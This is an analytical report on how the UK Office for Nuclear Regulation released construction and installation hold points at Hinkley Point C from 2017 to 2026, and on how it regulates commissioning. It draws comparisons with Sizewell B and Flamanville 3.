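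NNB GenCo responded with 34 actions, 16 of them linked directly to ONR's three issues. ONR also found that the company's process for releasing hold points was a limited test of whether the whole organisation was ready. NNB GenCo designed a separate assessment of its organisation to fill this gap and first tried it at the pumping station.

The supply chain caused a second problem. In 2016 it emerged that staff at AREVA's Creusot Forge in France, which made key components for Hinkley Point C, had falsified manufacturing records. ONR responded in late 2017 with its first Chief Nuclear Inspector's inspection, which examined how NNB GenCo managed its suppliers. Dalton (2018), in *UK Regulator Says Improvements Are Needed In Hinkley Point C Supply Chain*, reported that ONR rated the company's arrangements amber overall, meaning that some were below standard, and identified five areas to improve.

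The inspectors were "broadly satisfied" with the forge's new management system, according to New Power's *Nuclear regulator puts Hinkley Point C supply chain assurance on amber warning* (2018). But NNB GenCo, the forge's customer, could not show during the inspection that it had captured all the main lessons from Creusot Forge and passed them on to its key contractors.

### The pumping station, July 2018

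The pumping station, a partly buried concrete building in the highest safety class, supplies filtered seawater to the plant's cooling systems. Hold point 2.2.1 prevented NNB GenCo from pouring the building's foundation raft. In its report on the request, ONR (2018) explained that it had used powers in the company's own arrangements under LC 19(1). Government lawyers had confirmed that ONR could use these powers to control selected stages.

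The derived power made the agreement easier to issue, because the superintending inspector who headed the ONR team for Hinkley Point C could sign it. The two construction consents went to the head of ONR's new reactors work. The technical assessment was also narrower, covering only civil engineering, external hazards, mechanical engineering and fault studies (the analysis of what happens when equipment fails). ONR found no security or safeguards questions to consider.

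ONR still examined the company's organisation and licence compliance as well as the design, and its project assessment report was 35 pages long. For the licensee, the paperwork was much the same as for a consent. The main differences were the legal consequences of ignoring the hold point and the breadth of the technical questions.

Most of the design questions were about leaving room for later changes. ONR wanted enough margin in the cooling pipes, pumps and heat exchangers for the building to accommodate higher flows if the detailed design needed them. After the civil engineering inspector had finished, ONR learned of a problem with how the designers had modelled friction between the building and the material packed around it. NNB GenCo ran further calculations and found that the raft had enough margin, and the inspector kept his original recommendation.

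Organisation was the harder part of the decision because NNB GenCo had not finished correcting the shortfalls against LC 17 that the supply-chain inspection had found. The inspector leading on licence compliance nevertheless thought it would be "disproportionate" to recommend withholding agreement, since the pumping station involved relatively little work and the company was generally controlling activity on the site properly.

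Before agreeing, ONR required NNB GenCo to complete the concrete actions needed for this stage. By July, ONR had closed two of the three concrete issues and downgraded the third to level 4. When ONR wrote its report, a contractor's plan for looking after the new structures during construction was the one item still open on the company's own list. NNB GenCo expected to have the plan by mid-July, well before the builders needed to start. ONR accepted the report on 26 July, eight weeks after the formal request, and issued its agreement as licence instrument 511.

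An inspector could reasonably have been stricter about a building in the top safety class. But ONR would have a second chance to withhold consent later that year, for the nuclear island, and it identified areas where it needed to see more progress first.

### The nuclear island, November 2018

Hold point 1.2.2 covered the "common raft", a cross-shaped concrete slab of about 6,800 square metres, typically 4 metres thick beneath the reactor. It supports the unit 1 reactor building, the fuel building and four blocks of safety equipment. Pouring it fixes how the buildings will respond to an earthquake and limits the space inside them. In its report on this consent, ONR (2018) described the pour as an expression of confidence in the design's maturity.

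The safety case was again incomplete. NNB GenCo had by now submitted its new pre-construction safety report, but ONR found that the company's safety cases needed substantial improvement. The new report also did not adequately justify the raft, so the company wrote another report to do so. In March 2018 ONR sampled the safety case for offshore works to check how the company produced its safety cases, and found the process adequate. It also made NNB GenCo set out how it would keep the safety case up to date after the concrete was in place.

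Inspectors in sixteen technical areas, from reactor chemistry to human factors, examined the safety case. All of them supported consent, although the design was not finished. The company was "decoupling" parts of the work, which meant building on some design assumptions that it would fully justify only after construction. ONR's civil engineering inspector saw risks in this and judged them acceptable.

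ONR acknowledged that fixing the raft might rule out a safer option that nobody had yet identified. Its inspectors judged this risk acceptably small because the design was settled enough. To remove the risk entirely, ONR would have had to wait for a complete design. The inspectors recorded the points that needed more evidence as regulatory issues to pursue after release.

Three major design changes were still in progress at the same time. One altered access to the reactor cavity and the fuel transfer area. Another redesigned the safeguard buildings' ventilation and chilled water systems, which had worried ONR before the first concrete was poured. The third adapted the fuel building because NNB GenCo had decided to store spent fuel dry. The company had not produced all the evidence for these changes, and inspectors were content to receive the rest later.

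ONR wanted evidence on 118 findings from the generic design assessment before construction of the raft, nearly three times as many as for the galleries. NNB GenCo had fully resolved most of them. For a small number, ONR accepted partial progress or agreed to a later deadline.

ONR had worried for some time that NNB GenCo had too few quality specialists. It was now satisfied that the company had them in post "or under recruitment", so it counted people not yet hired towards the requirement. An independent review commissioned by the company also found the numbers sufficient. Inspectors who looked at safety culture in July 2018 saw adequate progress but expected it to be difficult to maintain as the workforce and supply chain grew.

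ONR also visited suppliers. It judged that NNB GenCo was effectively overseeing Japan Steel Works, which was making parts of the reactor vessel, and had thoroughly assessed Boccard, a maker of stainless steel pipes in Portugal. By November, ONR had closed the concrete issues and those from the Chief Nuclear Inspector's inspection. Inspectors had also found weaknesses in how NNB GenCo preserved and maintained the new structures during construction, and ONR checked that it had taken sufficient steps to address them.

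NNB GenCo's board approved the release on 2 November, and ONR accepted its own assessment report on 7 November. ONR had finished the first draft on 10 October, before the company formally asked for permission, so nearly all the assessment took place before the request. The consent was licence instrument 518.

### Mechanical and electrical installation, November 2021

The next big step was to fill the buildings with pipes, cables and ventilation, which the industry calls bulk MEH installation (mechanical, electrical, and heating, ventilation and air conditioning). According to Construction Enquirer's *Hinkley Point C gets green light to start ‘mammoth’ M&E works* (2022), the programme covered about 4,000 rooms, 380 kilometres of pipework and 9,000 kilometres of cabling. The workforce would peak at about 4,000.

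ONR controlled the start with an agreement, licence instrument 522, which it issued on 25 November 2021, according to its *Site Report for Hinkley Point C*. LC 19(4) provides only for consents, so the agreement must have relied on a derived power, like the one for the pumping station. In early 2022, ONR announced the decision in *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* and published its 36-page assessment.

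NNB GenCo had formed a new alliance with four suppliers to do the work: Balfour Beatty Bailey, Doosan, Cavendish and Altrad. All four knew the nuclear industry, but they had not worked together in this arrangement, and many of their workers would be new to nuclear construction. In an assessment quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, ONR said that NNB GenCo's plans for developing its own organisation were "yet to be stress tested" and that the supply, training and supervision of the workforce was a "major challenge".

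ONR prepared by asking overseas regulators about other stations with the same type of reactor. Flamanville in France had run into problems at this stage that Taishan in China had not. ONR also inspected the state of the design in August 2021, including how NNB GenCo managed risks from unfinished studies (ONR, *MEH1 system design substantiation and maturity*, 2021). A year earlier, it had checked how the company dealt with manufactured parts that did not meet their specifications (ONR, *LC17*, 2020).

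ONR had again become concerned about safety culture and organisational learning, especially after an important member of staff left the project. By November it had largely resolved these concerns but wanted to keep monitoring both areas. It also found shortfalls in how NNB GenCo monitored health and safety and audited fire safety.

ONR had a more serious remaining doubt about manufacturing, which was that wider problems in the supply chain "could challenge whether all the equipment delivered to site will be fit for purpose". It decided not to delay the start, because the alliance would mostly install pipe supports, cable trays and ventilation ducts for the first six months. NNB GenCo could use that time to improve confidence in the more important equipment. In return, ONR expected closer management of the first installation work, and it planned to examine more closely how the alliance handled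 and installed cables.

This made sensible use of the order of the work, since a badly fitted cable tray is much easier to replace than a reactor foundation. But ONR let the alliance start before it had shown that it could run installation at full scale, which it could show only by doing the work. Inspectors were still checking in September 2025, when they examined how NNB GenCo and the alliance scheduled, controlled and changed the work. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) reports that they rated the management systems green.

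### From documents to workmanship

ONR's evidence changed as the station was built. In early 2017 it had to rely mainly on design documents, company procedures and interviews, because there was almost no safety-related construction to inspect. After the faulty concrete, it could also ask whether people on the site followed the procedures. By late 2021 much of its attention was on whether the alliance could supervise thousands of workers and whether factories were making parts correctly.

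The change is clearest in ONR's work on the nuclear steam supply system, which includes the reactor vessel, the steam generators and the main coolant pumps. Between the nuclear island consent and June 2022, ONR (2022) carried out 28 inspections and other interventions on the structural integrity of the plant, and 24 of these concerned how NNB GenCo controlled and managed these components. The work led to thirteen regulatory issues, and the company had resolved all but one by then.

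ONR had also added a hold point in early 2018 for the arrival of the first major reactor component, after NNB GenCo found poor performance at Framatome, the successor to AREVA's reactor business. At the first concrete, ONR had put aside its concern about AREVA because the galleries did not depend on the company's work, but the new hold point applied to the components themselves.

ONR's later assessments still covered design, but ONR had less opportunity to change it. Once the raft was in place, ONR increasingly assessed whether the builders and manufacturers had produced what the safety case described.

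### Whether ONR's concerns delayed the work

ONR's concerns about organisation, safety culture or suppliers do not appear to have delayed any of these four releases. ONR granted the first consent within the three months it normally advises licensees to allow. It agreed to the pumping station before the builders needed to start. In July 2018 it expected work on the nuclear island to begin later that year, and it gave consent in November. Gerrard's *Hinkley Point C work approaches M&E and HVAC installation phase* reported in October 2021 that the project would reach the installation hold point in November, and ONR released the hold point that month.

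ONR's objections could have delayed NNB GenCo's formal requests, which came only after months of discussion, and the time between request and release would not include that delay. ONR also had little reason to record work that might have started sooner, because it wrote its reports to justify releasing the hold points. The reports do show that ONR twice decided its concerns did not justify waiting, at the pumping station and before bulk installation.

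The hold points still influenced NNB GenCo, which knew each time that ONR could refuse the next release. The company had to correct its safety justification before pouring the first concrete, and improve its quality management and control of contractors before building the nuclear island. This approach depends on another hold point coming before the unresolved problem can do much harm, so it would be weaker towards the end of a project.

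Two of the four permissions were consents under LC 19(4). ONR's next LC 19(4) consent was for installing the unit 1 reactor pressure vessel (ONR, *LC 19(4) Consent*, 2025).

| Release | Hold point | Power | Licence instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | First nuclear safety concrete (1.2.1) | Consent, primary power, LC 19(4) | 509 |
| July 2018 | Unit 1 pumping station (2.2.1) | Agreement, derived power, LC 19(1) | 511 |
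| November 2018 | Unit 1 nuclear island concrete (1.2.2) | Consent, primary power, LC 19(4) | 518 |
| November 2021 | Bulk MEH installation, unit 1 nuclear island | Agreement, derived power, LC 19 | 522 |

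## How the reactor pressure vessel hold point was set and released, 2022 to 2025

The third consent for construction at Hinkley Point C covered the installation of unit 1's reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that will hold the fuel and cooling water. The vessel is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. NNB GenCo classes it as a "high integrity component", which means the plant's design makes no allowance for its failure. The company therefore has to argue that the vessel will not fail, whereas for most equipment it can argue that the plant would cope with a failure. ONR expects evidence on the vessel's materials, manufacturing and inspection that goes beyond what the design code requires.

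Much of that evidence comes from the factories that made the vessel, and some of it was unfinished or in doubt when the vessel left France. This is the main reason ONR applied its strongest form of permission to what was otherwise a lifting job.

### The hold point that went to another component

In early 2018, after poor performance at Framatome, ONR added a hold point on the arrival of the first major reactor component. ONR and NNB GenCo expected this to be the reactor pressure vessel, but during 2020 it became clear that the casing of a main coolant pump would arrive first. The casing was a simple one-piece casting from an Italian factory where nobody had raised quality concerns, so ONR could learn little from it about how NNB GenCo supervised Framatome's factories in France.

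In June 2022 ONR recommended an agreement to release the hold point for the casing, while acknowledging that its original intention would "not be fully met". The problem was that ONR and the company had defined the hold point by the first shipment instead of by the vessel, so when the schedule changed, it applied to the casing, which hardly needed it.

NNB GenCo committed to giving its own hold point panel the same standard of evidence before the vessel was due to arrive. ONR welcomed this but did not want to rely on it alone. In December 2021, ONR had adopted a plan to use flexible permissioning, which needs no licence instrument, to control the release of the vessel and several other components from the factory. NNB GenCo had to change its LC 19 arrangements first because the method was new to the project.

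### Release from the factory, November 2022

When ONR made that plan, it had open regulatory issues about the vessel's resistance to cracking, the programme for monitoring how radiation would affect its steel, and the welding of the control rod mechanisms. It also noted "significant schedule pressures" on finishing the vessel.

In October 2022 inspectors sampled the manufacturing records at Framatome's St Marcel factory, where a previous inspection had found shortfalls in record-keeping. ONR found the sampled records complete and the improvements on course, and rated the inspection green.

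NNB GenCo released the vessel from the factory in November, with ONR's permission and a list of 20 "open points" to resolve later. Before installation, ONR wanted to see the remaining work supporting the high integrity claims. It also wanted confidence that St Marcel's earlier quality shortfalls had not undermined the safety case, and that irregular records at Japan Steel Works, which had forged parts for the reactor, did not threaten the vessel's integrity.

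Letting the vessel ship with this much outstanding was reasonable, because NNB GenCo could still run more tests while it was in store or decide not to install it. The vessel reached Hinkley Point C in February 2023, according to EDF Energy's *First nuclear reactor for a generation is fitted to British power station* (2024).

### The Japan Steel Works records

In May 2022 Japan Steel Works disclosed that its Muroran plant had altered test results, mainly for turbines in thermal power stations. The company said at first that a dedicated quality department had protected its nuclear work. A group of operators and manufacturers led by EDF investigated and found no irregularities in products for French nuclear plants.

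On 14 November 2022, the month the vessel left its factory, a special committee that included outside lawyers reported irregularities in twenty components for the nuclear industry, the oldest dating from 2013. Six were for EDF orders, according to *Irregularities in equipment manufacturing at Japan Steel Works* (2023), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, ASN.

ASN went to Japan that December to find out why EDF's group had missed the irregularities, and explained the failure in a letter to EDF, *Monitoring of outside contractors* (2023). The group had asked for the files on the non-nuclear equipment already under suspicion, and Japan Steel Works had provided only those. The plant's staff had recorded irregularities in internal communication sheets, which the group did not receive. Routine monitoring by EDF and the manufacturers during production had also missed the problem, and the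 plant's quality assurance department had played a part in it.

This weakened the evidence that the Hinkley Point C vessel was sound, though it did not prove that the vessel was defective. It also cast some doubt on ONR's 2018 judgement that NNB GenCo was overseeing Japan Steel Works effectively.

ONR inspected the follow-up work in May 2023. By then, Framatome was running a second investigation, which ONR considered comprehensive. NNB GenCo had independently repeated the ultrasonic inspections of the forgings. It also proposed a fairly small number of mechanical tests at an accredited French laboratory, because it was not fully confident in the independence of the laboratory that had done the original tests.

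The tests use small pieces of metal cut from each forging, so the results are reliable only if those pieces are labelled correctly. ASN had pointed out that having an outside body mark the pieces makes cheating harder. For some of the Hinkley Point C forgings, nobody had supervised the marking and removal of the pieces, although ONR saw evidence that the risk of misrepresentation was low. ONR rated the inspection amber. NNB GenCo had not systematically reviewed the evidence for each forging or produced an overall plan, so inspectors could not tell whether the extra tests would be enough.

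### Why ONR chose its strongest power

ONR had already decided to control the installation through a primary power. Its internal board for this type of reactor endorsed the approach in March 2023, and ONR issued the specification, licence instrument 525, in July.

ONR accepted that the lift alone did not merit this. The main dangers were injuring workers, damaging the vessel or hitting other equipment, and ONR would probably not have used a licence instrument for those at all. It used one because of unresolved questions about the vessel's manufacture, including the Japanese records. Another reason, which ONR called "an important factor" in the decision, was that it wanted to publish the basis for its confidence in such an important component.

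The unresolved questions were a good reason for a formal stop. LC 19(4) lets ONR consider more than the hazards of the stage itself, and installation was the last convenient time to reject the vessel, because once welders have joined the coolant pipes to it, the cost of replacing it weighs against rejection.

The wish to publish is a less convincing reason for using a primary power. Flexible permissioning leaves only a short decision record, but ONR had already published full assessments of agreements under derived powers, such as the one for the pumping station. An agreement would have produced the same kind of public report. The consent added the threat of prosecution and a more senior signature within ONR.

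### How NNB GenCo decided it was ready

The company had to satisfy itself before it applied to ONR. Its hold point procedure begins with a management expectations document, which lists what the project must achieve before release. The vessel's document set out 26 expectations under 11 themes, covering subjects from the design of the lifting equipment to emergency arrangements. One risk it addressed was starting installation without enough evidence that the Japan Steel Works findings did not affect the vessel.

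The hold point panel, a standing internal group at the company, considered this document on 12 April 2023. The nuclear safety committee advised on it in June, the company revised it, and the panel's chair confirmed the endorsed version in early October. NNB GenCo therefore settled its criteria about nine months before the panel began judging the evidence. This order is a useful safeguard, because a company that writes its criteria after seeing the evidence can choose ones it already meets.

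Staff then assembled a pack of evidence for each expectation, and a hold point review document set out the evidence as a whole. The panel examined the packs on 11 July and 29 August 2024. A member of ONR's structural integrity team watched the August meeting and thought the panel's challenge was effective. The panel agreed that the company could lift the hold point once it had finished the tasks in its residual action plan, which lists work unfinished at the time of the panel's review.

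The internal nuclear regulator, a team within NNB GenCo, separately reviewed whether the project was ready. It agreed to the release, which the company calls giving "concurrence", subject to three more actions that went into the residual action plan. Under the procedure, the head of the team, the panel's chair and the hold point manager must all sign off the plan before the work starts.

On 25 September 2024, the nuclear safety committee spent 90 minutes considering the review document and the internal regulator's findings, and every member supported release. ONR's observer noted that the meeting ended a series of discussions in which the company had already dealt with members' comments. The unanimous result is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier comments and the company's responses to them.

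ONR has some control over who gives this advice. It approves the committee's terms of reference, and it also reviewed the members' qualifications and experience when it assessed the proposed committee for Sizewell C. Later changes need ONR's approval too. For example, ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) recommended accepting amended terms for the Hinkley Point C committee.

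ONR relied heavily on these internal checks, and made the company's process for judging its own readiness one of the three main subjects of its assessment. The company's staff know the project better than any inspector and can look for problems before inspectors do. But several layers of checking can all miss the same problem. At Japan Steel Works, the plant's quality department, the manufacturers and EDF all failed to stop or detect the same irregularities.

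### What ONR checked for itself

ONR had done most of its assessment before NNB GenCo applied for consent in October 2024. The site inspector had reported in July and the structural integrity inspectors in September.

The structural integrity inspectors reviewed each of the 20 open points from the factory, along with the relevant findings from the generic design assessment. They also agreed that NNB GenCo had met seven commitments, most of which predated its 2012 licence. Several of these commitments concerned fracture toughness, a measure of how well the steel resists crack growth.

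The site inspector examined whether the site was ready to receive the vessel. The main civil engineering problem was the ring that would support it. Builders had struggled to install the ring, had cut steel reinforcing bars to make room for it and had changed the specification of the surrounding concrete. ONR spent months establishing what had happened before it accepted the company's response.

Inspectors also checked the commissioning of the reactor building's crane. NNB GenCo had limited the building to 220 people at a time because of the fire risk, and had tightened the rules on cleanliness and access as the building became more like a factory than a construction site. The lifting method was the same as at other stations with this type of reactor, and the company had experience of other complex lifts, including that of the reactor building's dome.

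As further support, the site inspector cited 57 inspections at Hinkley Point C since April 2023, with 49 rated green and 10 amber. Those ratings add up to 59, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The mistake probably didn't affect the decision, because the inspector also considered whether the amber ratings were relevant to the vessel. But it was careless in a report ONR produced partly to explain itself to the public.

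### What stayed open

When NNB GenCo applied for consent, its residual action plan still had 12 open items. The company planned to close them in the four weeks before the vessel was due to leave its store, and committed to telling ONR as it finished each one. ONR planned to issue the consent about a week before the move.

The release was conditional. ONR's inspectors could recommend consent while the work continued, but ONR could withhold its signature until it was satisfied with the progress. Any item still open in the last week would have depended on the company's own procedure, which required all three signatures before the vessel moved.

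ONR allowed other matters to remain open after installation:

| Matter | Number relevant to the vessel | Open or deferred | Why ONR accepted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open points from the factory release | 20 | 6 | The remaining work would mostly provide further confirmation of the vessel's integrity |
| Findings from the generic design assessment | 64 | 15 | The project had scheduled the work for after installation |
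| Structural integrity issues that ONR had raised since 2018 | 9 | 1 | The company was making good progress |
| New issue that ONR raised during the assessment | 1 | 1 | ONR judged the shortfall minor |

The deferral of the 15 design findings is hard to judge from outside. Some evidence about a vessel may be obtainable only once it is in place, and a deadline set at the design stage can turn out to be wrong. But ONR explained only that the related activities came later in the schedule, and did not say that they had to. In 2022 it had already moved three findings about forgings from the pump casing hold point to the vessel's installation, which was sensible because the casing was not a forging. ONR did not name the 15 deferred findings in its published report, so it is unclear whether any finding was moved twice.

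The six open points were more awkward because they concerned the integrity of the vessel itself. NNB GenCo was to finish this work before hot functional testing, a later stage of commissioning, and ONR would follow it through routine oversight. By the time any bad result emerged, the vessel would be in the reactor pit with pipes attached. ONR's policy on foreclosing options is supposed to prevent this situation, but ONR accepted the risk because its specialists thought a bad result was unlikely.

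Both remaining structural integrity issues concerned the "safe ends", pieces of metal that the factory welds to the vessel's nozzles so that welders on the site do not have to join two different metals. The older issue was whether the company had adequately demonstrated their strength under tension, and the new one was the combined risk to them. Site welders complete the cooling circuit by welding pipes to the safe ends, so any correction would become harder soon after installation, well before hot functional testing.

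ONR also had an open issue about how NNB GenCo monitored lifting operations across the site. The issue did not delay the vessel, because the company had made significant progress and planned extra supervision for this lift. Later events suggest the weakness in monitoring was real. In November 2025 ONR inspected the company's response to three incidents in which installation work had damaged a pump casing and two steam generators. The company had repaired the damage, and none of the incidents involved the vessel. EDF Energy had planned to fit the steam generators in 2025, so at least two of the incidents probably happened after the vessel was installed.

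At the same inspection, ONR found the plan for lifting the next large component, the pressuriser, "overly complex", but still rated the arrangements green. The extra supervision may well have protected the vessel without fixing the wider problem.

On the whole, ONR's decision looks more like proportionate regulation than erosion of the hold point. NNB GenCo had closed 14 of the 20 points and eight of the nine earlier structural issues, and ONR's specialists had considered what remained. The weaker part of the decision was setting the deadline for the other six points after the hold point, the stage ONR had chosen for settling such doubts.

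### Consent, installation and publication

ONR issued the consent, licence instrument 529, in November 2024 (ONR, 2025). Contractors used a self-propelled transporter to move the vessel from its store, then lifted it to an opening 19.5 metres up and slid it on rails through the fuel building into the reactor building. They turned it upright and lowered it onto the support ring, with 40 millimetres of clearance on either side. They finished on 3 December, according to EDF Energy. It was the first reactor installed at a British power station since Sizewell B's in 1991.

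The vessel had by then been on site for almost 22 months, but the hold point was probably not the main cause of the wait. The reactor building had received its dome less than a year earlier, and ONR took about a month to answer the formal request, well within its usual three months.

ONR did not publish its reasons until after the vessel was installed, so the public could not question them beforehand. *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024) announced the consent in December, and ONR published its assessment in February 2025.

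The assessment report also omitted the results of the independent tests prompted by the Japan Steel Works irregularities, the subject that had caused most doubt. ONR listed the tests among the matters its specialists had examined. The results presumably satisfied them, because the only earlier structural issue still open concerned the safe ends, but readers have to infer this, despite ONR's stated wish to publish its reasons.

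ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) credited the regulator's "enabling approach" with supporting the installation's timely completion. Nothing in ONR's assessment shows that it lowered its standard to meet the schedule. But a regulator that counts timely construction among its successes has some incentive to accept a promise of later evidence. This is another reason to publish the details of what it accepted.

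### A lighter release for the second vessel

ONR used less formal control for unit 2. Its 2021 plan included a flexible permission for the second vessel's release from the factory, but ONR had dropped it by October 2025. Inspectors instead checked how NNB GenCo controlled the release, using the records for one of the vessel's eight nozzles as a sample. ONR found that the company had improved its process since the first vessel and rated the inspection green. The vessel reached the site in January 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

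For the installation, ONR used flexible permissioning and a single readiness inspection in May 2026. The inspector advised the company on four sensitive tasks in the lifting plan, and the company made improvements before the inspection ended. ONR did not require the company to complete the remaining preparations before it gave permission, because it had enough confidence in the company's hold point process and internal regulator. For unit 1, ONR had planned to time its consent around the company's progress on the outstanding items.

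In ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026), Mahtab Khan, ONR's head of regulation at Hinkley Point C, explained the difference by saying that the first installation was complex and had no British precedent in over 30 years, while the second could draw on confidence gained from the first. This fits ONR's guidance that inspectors can concentrate on what has changed across a series of similar permissions.

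The damage to three components is the best argument for more caution. It showed that a successful first lift did not guarantee the next one, and Framatome, which was in charge of installing those components, also controlled the second vessel's lift. But the damage was repairable, and a readiness inspection checks a lifting plan more directly than another long assessment of the vessel's steel would. If the inspection had gone badly, ONR could still have required its consent for the second installation.

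## Permissions during commissioning, from first tests to full power

ONR let NNB GenCo install the unit 1 vessel with six points still open, which the company was to settle before hot functional testing. In that test, the company will run the reactor's cooling circuit at working temperature and pressure for the first time, without fuel. The test is part of commissioning, which has its own licence condition, LC 21.

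Commissioning, as the licence defines it, begins long before any fuel arrives, with work such as switching on a new switchboard, and continues through tests of the reactor at full power.

### What LC 21 requires

The first four paragraphs follow the pattern of LC 19, so ONR can specify, under 21(4), that a stage of commissioning needs its consent.

The rest of LC 21 has no equivalent in LC 19, because a test produces results that somebody has to judge. Under 21(5) the licensee must appoint suitably qualified people to control, witness, record and assess the tests. They work for the licensee or its contractors, and the condition does not require them to be independent of the team that wants the test to pass. *LC21*, ONR's guide for inspectors (updated in April 2026), partly fills this gap by telling inspectors to check the witnesses' independence and ability to challenge others. ONR inspectors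 also watch key tests and sample the reports.

Under condition 21(6), the licensee must keep full and accurate records of every test. Maintenance staff will use these records for decades, for example to compare a pump's performance with how it ran when new.

LC 21(7) forbids the licensee to operate any plant that may affect safety until it has considered a report on the relevant stage of commissioning, with the test results, and a safety case. The safety case must cover every modification since construction began and anything the tests revealed. The licensee must consider both documents under its own arrangements, whether or not ONR gets involved. Under 21(8), ONR can notify the licensee that it wants to see the safety case, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent before it operates the plant.

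LC 21(7) makes an exception for operating plant "for the purpose of commissioning", which includes the tests that bring a reactor up to full power. A consent under 21(8) could therefore come after the reactor had run at full power, when most of the hazards had already appeared. So the stops that matter most for safety are those ONR creates between stages under 21(4).

Under LC 4(5), ONR can also require the licensee of a new installation to get consent before bringing nuclear matter for it onto the site for the first time. Later deliveries depend only on the licensee's own arrangements for bringing in and storing nuclear matter, which LC 4 requires in any case.

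ONR expects more than LC 21 itself requires. For example, under the guide, licensees should classify commissioning work by its safety significance and consider the worst that could happen. Inspectors should also check that the licensee has completed and reviewed the report on each stage, and incorporated it into the safety case, before the next stage starts.

The guide lets a licensee take credit for tests at a manufacturer's works, and for "first plant only tests", which a designer runs on the first reactor of a type and does not repeat on later ones. This could help Hinkley Point C, since reactors of the same type already run in China, Finland and France. But the company has changed the design for Britain, so it would have to show that the change does not affect the test result it wants to rely on.

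### The sequence for a pressurised water reactor

Commissioning starts with component tests, in which workers flush pipes, energise switchboards, run pumps and check that each sensor's signal reaches the right cabinet. These tests introduce hazards from electricity, pressure and moving machinery into buildings full of people who are used to dead cables and empty pipes. Only the installation records can show that a system is complete and safe to switch on, so ONR pays close attention to the handover from installers to testers.

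The cold functional tests come next. The team fills the primary circuit, the loop that carries water through the reactor, mainly to check for leaks and clean the main pipes, according to World Nuclear News' *Tianwan 8 completes key commissioning tests* (2026), on a Chinese reactor. The team also raises the pressure well above normal. At Akkuyu 1 in Turkey, the pressure reached 24.5 megapascals, about one and a half times the operating pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Hydraulic tests completed at Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026). A pipe or vessel could now burst. The component tests must already have shown that the gauges and relief valves work, because a gauge that reads low could lead the team to put too much pressure on the vessel.

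For the hot functional tests, the team uses heat from the coolant pumps to bring the water to about 300°C. A failure at this temperature could release scalding steam, so the team first needs proof from the cold tests that the circuit is sound. The hot tests can also reveal problems that the cold tests cannot. For example, pipes expand when heated, so a support that fits a cold pipe may bend a hot one. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which has the same type of reactor as Hinkley Point C, hot tests showed excessive vibration in a pipe connected to the pressuriser, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure. The owner had to fit dampers to reduce the vibration.

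Akkuyu's hot tests were under way in November 2026. They cover vibration, pipework, safety systems and reactor controls, and use dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones (World Nuclear News, *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1*, 2026). Afterwards a team can open the vessel and look for wear or loose parts without needing radiation protection, which makes this inspection easier than any later one.

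Fuel can arrive before or after the hot tests. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so the new concerns are theft and an accidental chain reaction in the store. The relevant evidence comes from tests of the fuel building, its cranes and its security systems.

Fuel loading puts enough uranium in one place to sustain a chain reaction, which boron in the water prevents by absorbing neutrons. The main risks are diluting the boron by mistake, dropping a fuel assembly or putting one in the wrong position. By this point, the hot tests should have shown that the cooling and boron systems work together under realistic conditions. ONR also expects the licensee to have tested its emergency arrangements before active commissioning, the stage that uses radioactive material.

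After loading the fuel, the team closes the vessel and times how long the control rods take to drop into the core. The team needs this result before first criticality because the rods are the quickest way to stop a chain reaction. It then starts the reaction and holds it at almost zero power while physicists measure how strongly the rods and the water's temperature affect the reaction. Until then, the safety case has only calculated values of these effects for this core.

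The team needs those measurements before it raises the power, which it does in steps. The new hazard is decay heat, which the products of the reaction keep giving off after the reactor shuts down. After a long run, it starts at roughly 6 per cent of the previous power. A reactor like those at Hinkley Point C produces about 4,500 megawatts of heat at full power, so operators would have to remove about 270 megawatts just after shutdown, compared with about 68 megawatts if it had been running at a quarter of full power. Raising the power in steps therefore lets the team test the cooling systems and automatic shutdowns at each level before moving to one where a failure would be more serious.

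Repairs also get harder as commissioning proceeds. A fitter can climb into the vessel after the hot tests, but after a few months at power the same job needs shielding and remote tools.

### Sizewell B, 1995

Britain last completed this sequence at Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. The state-owned company Nuclear Electric built it, and ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, regulated it. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 31 January 1995. It started supplying the grid on 14 February and entered commercial operation on 22 September.

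The hardest question was about the software in Sizewell B's main protection system, which shuts the reactor down when measurements go out of range. The system's computers ran about 100,000 lines of code. The designers originally wanted to claim that it would fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. The final case weakened this claim to one failure in 1,000 and relied on a simpler backup system that did not use computers.

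Testing alone could not easily support the higher claim. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 demands, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1 per cent at about 4,600 tests. Engineers therefore need about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that the system is at least that good. For one failure in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Nobody could run that many shutdowns on the reactor, so the evidence had to come from test rigs and analysis of the code. The regulator and the company had to address most of the reliability question before fuel loading, because commissioning could not settle it.

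### Flamanville 3, 2017 to 2025

Commissioning was much harder at EDF's Flamanville 3 in Normandy, which is the same type of reactor as those at Hinkley Point C. EDF began cold tests in December 2017 and hoped to load fuel about a year later. In 2018 it reported poor welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor building to the turbine. Eight of the welds were hard to reach because they were where the pipes pass through the building's double wall.

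EDF had said it would make these pipes so well that the design did not need to allow for a break, much as NNB GenCo argues for its reactor vessel. The welds fell short of that standard. EDF proposed to repair the eight welds in about 2024, after the reactor had started. In June 2019 ASN, the French regulator, rejected this because EDF could repair them before start-up, and the safety of the pipes would be hard to justify until the later repair.

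The decision delayed EDF by years, but it was a sound use of a stop. The repair needed robots even in an uncontaminated plant, and the claim about the pipes would have been weakest while the reactor was running. EDF finished its first full set of hot tests in early 2020, repaired the welds and ran more hot tests in late 2023.

ASN had meanwhile let fuel onto the site in October 2020, so the fuel waited more than three years for a reactor that could use it. The later stages went as follows:

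| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | ASN authorised commissioning, which allowed fuel loading |
| 8 May 2024 | EDF started loading fuel |
| 2 September 2024 | ASN agreed to the first chain reaction |
| 3 September 2024 | First chain reaction |
| 21 December 2024 | First electricity to the grid |
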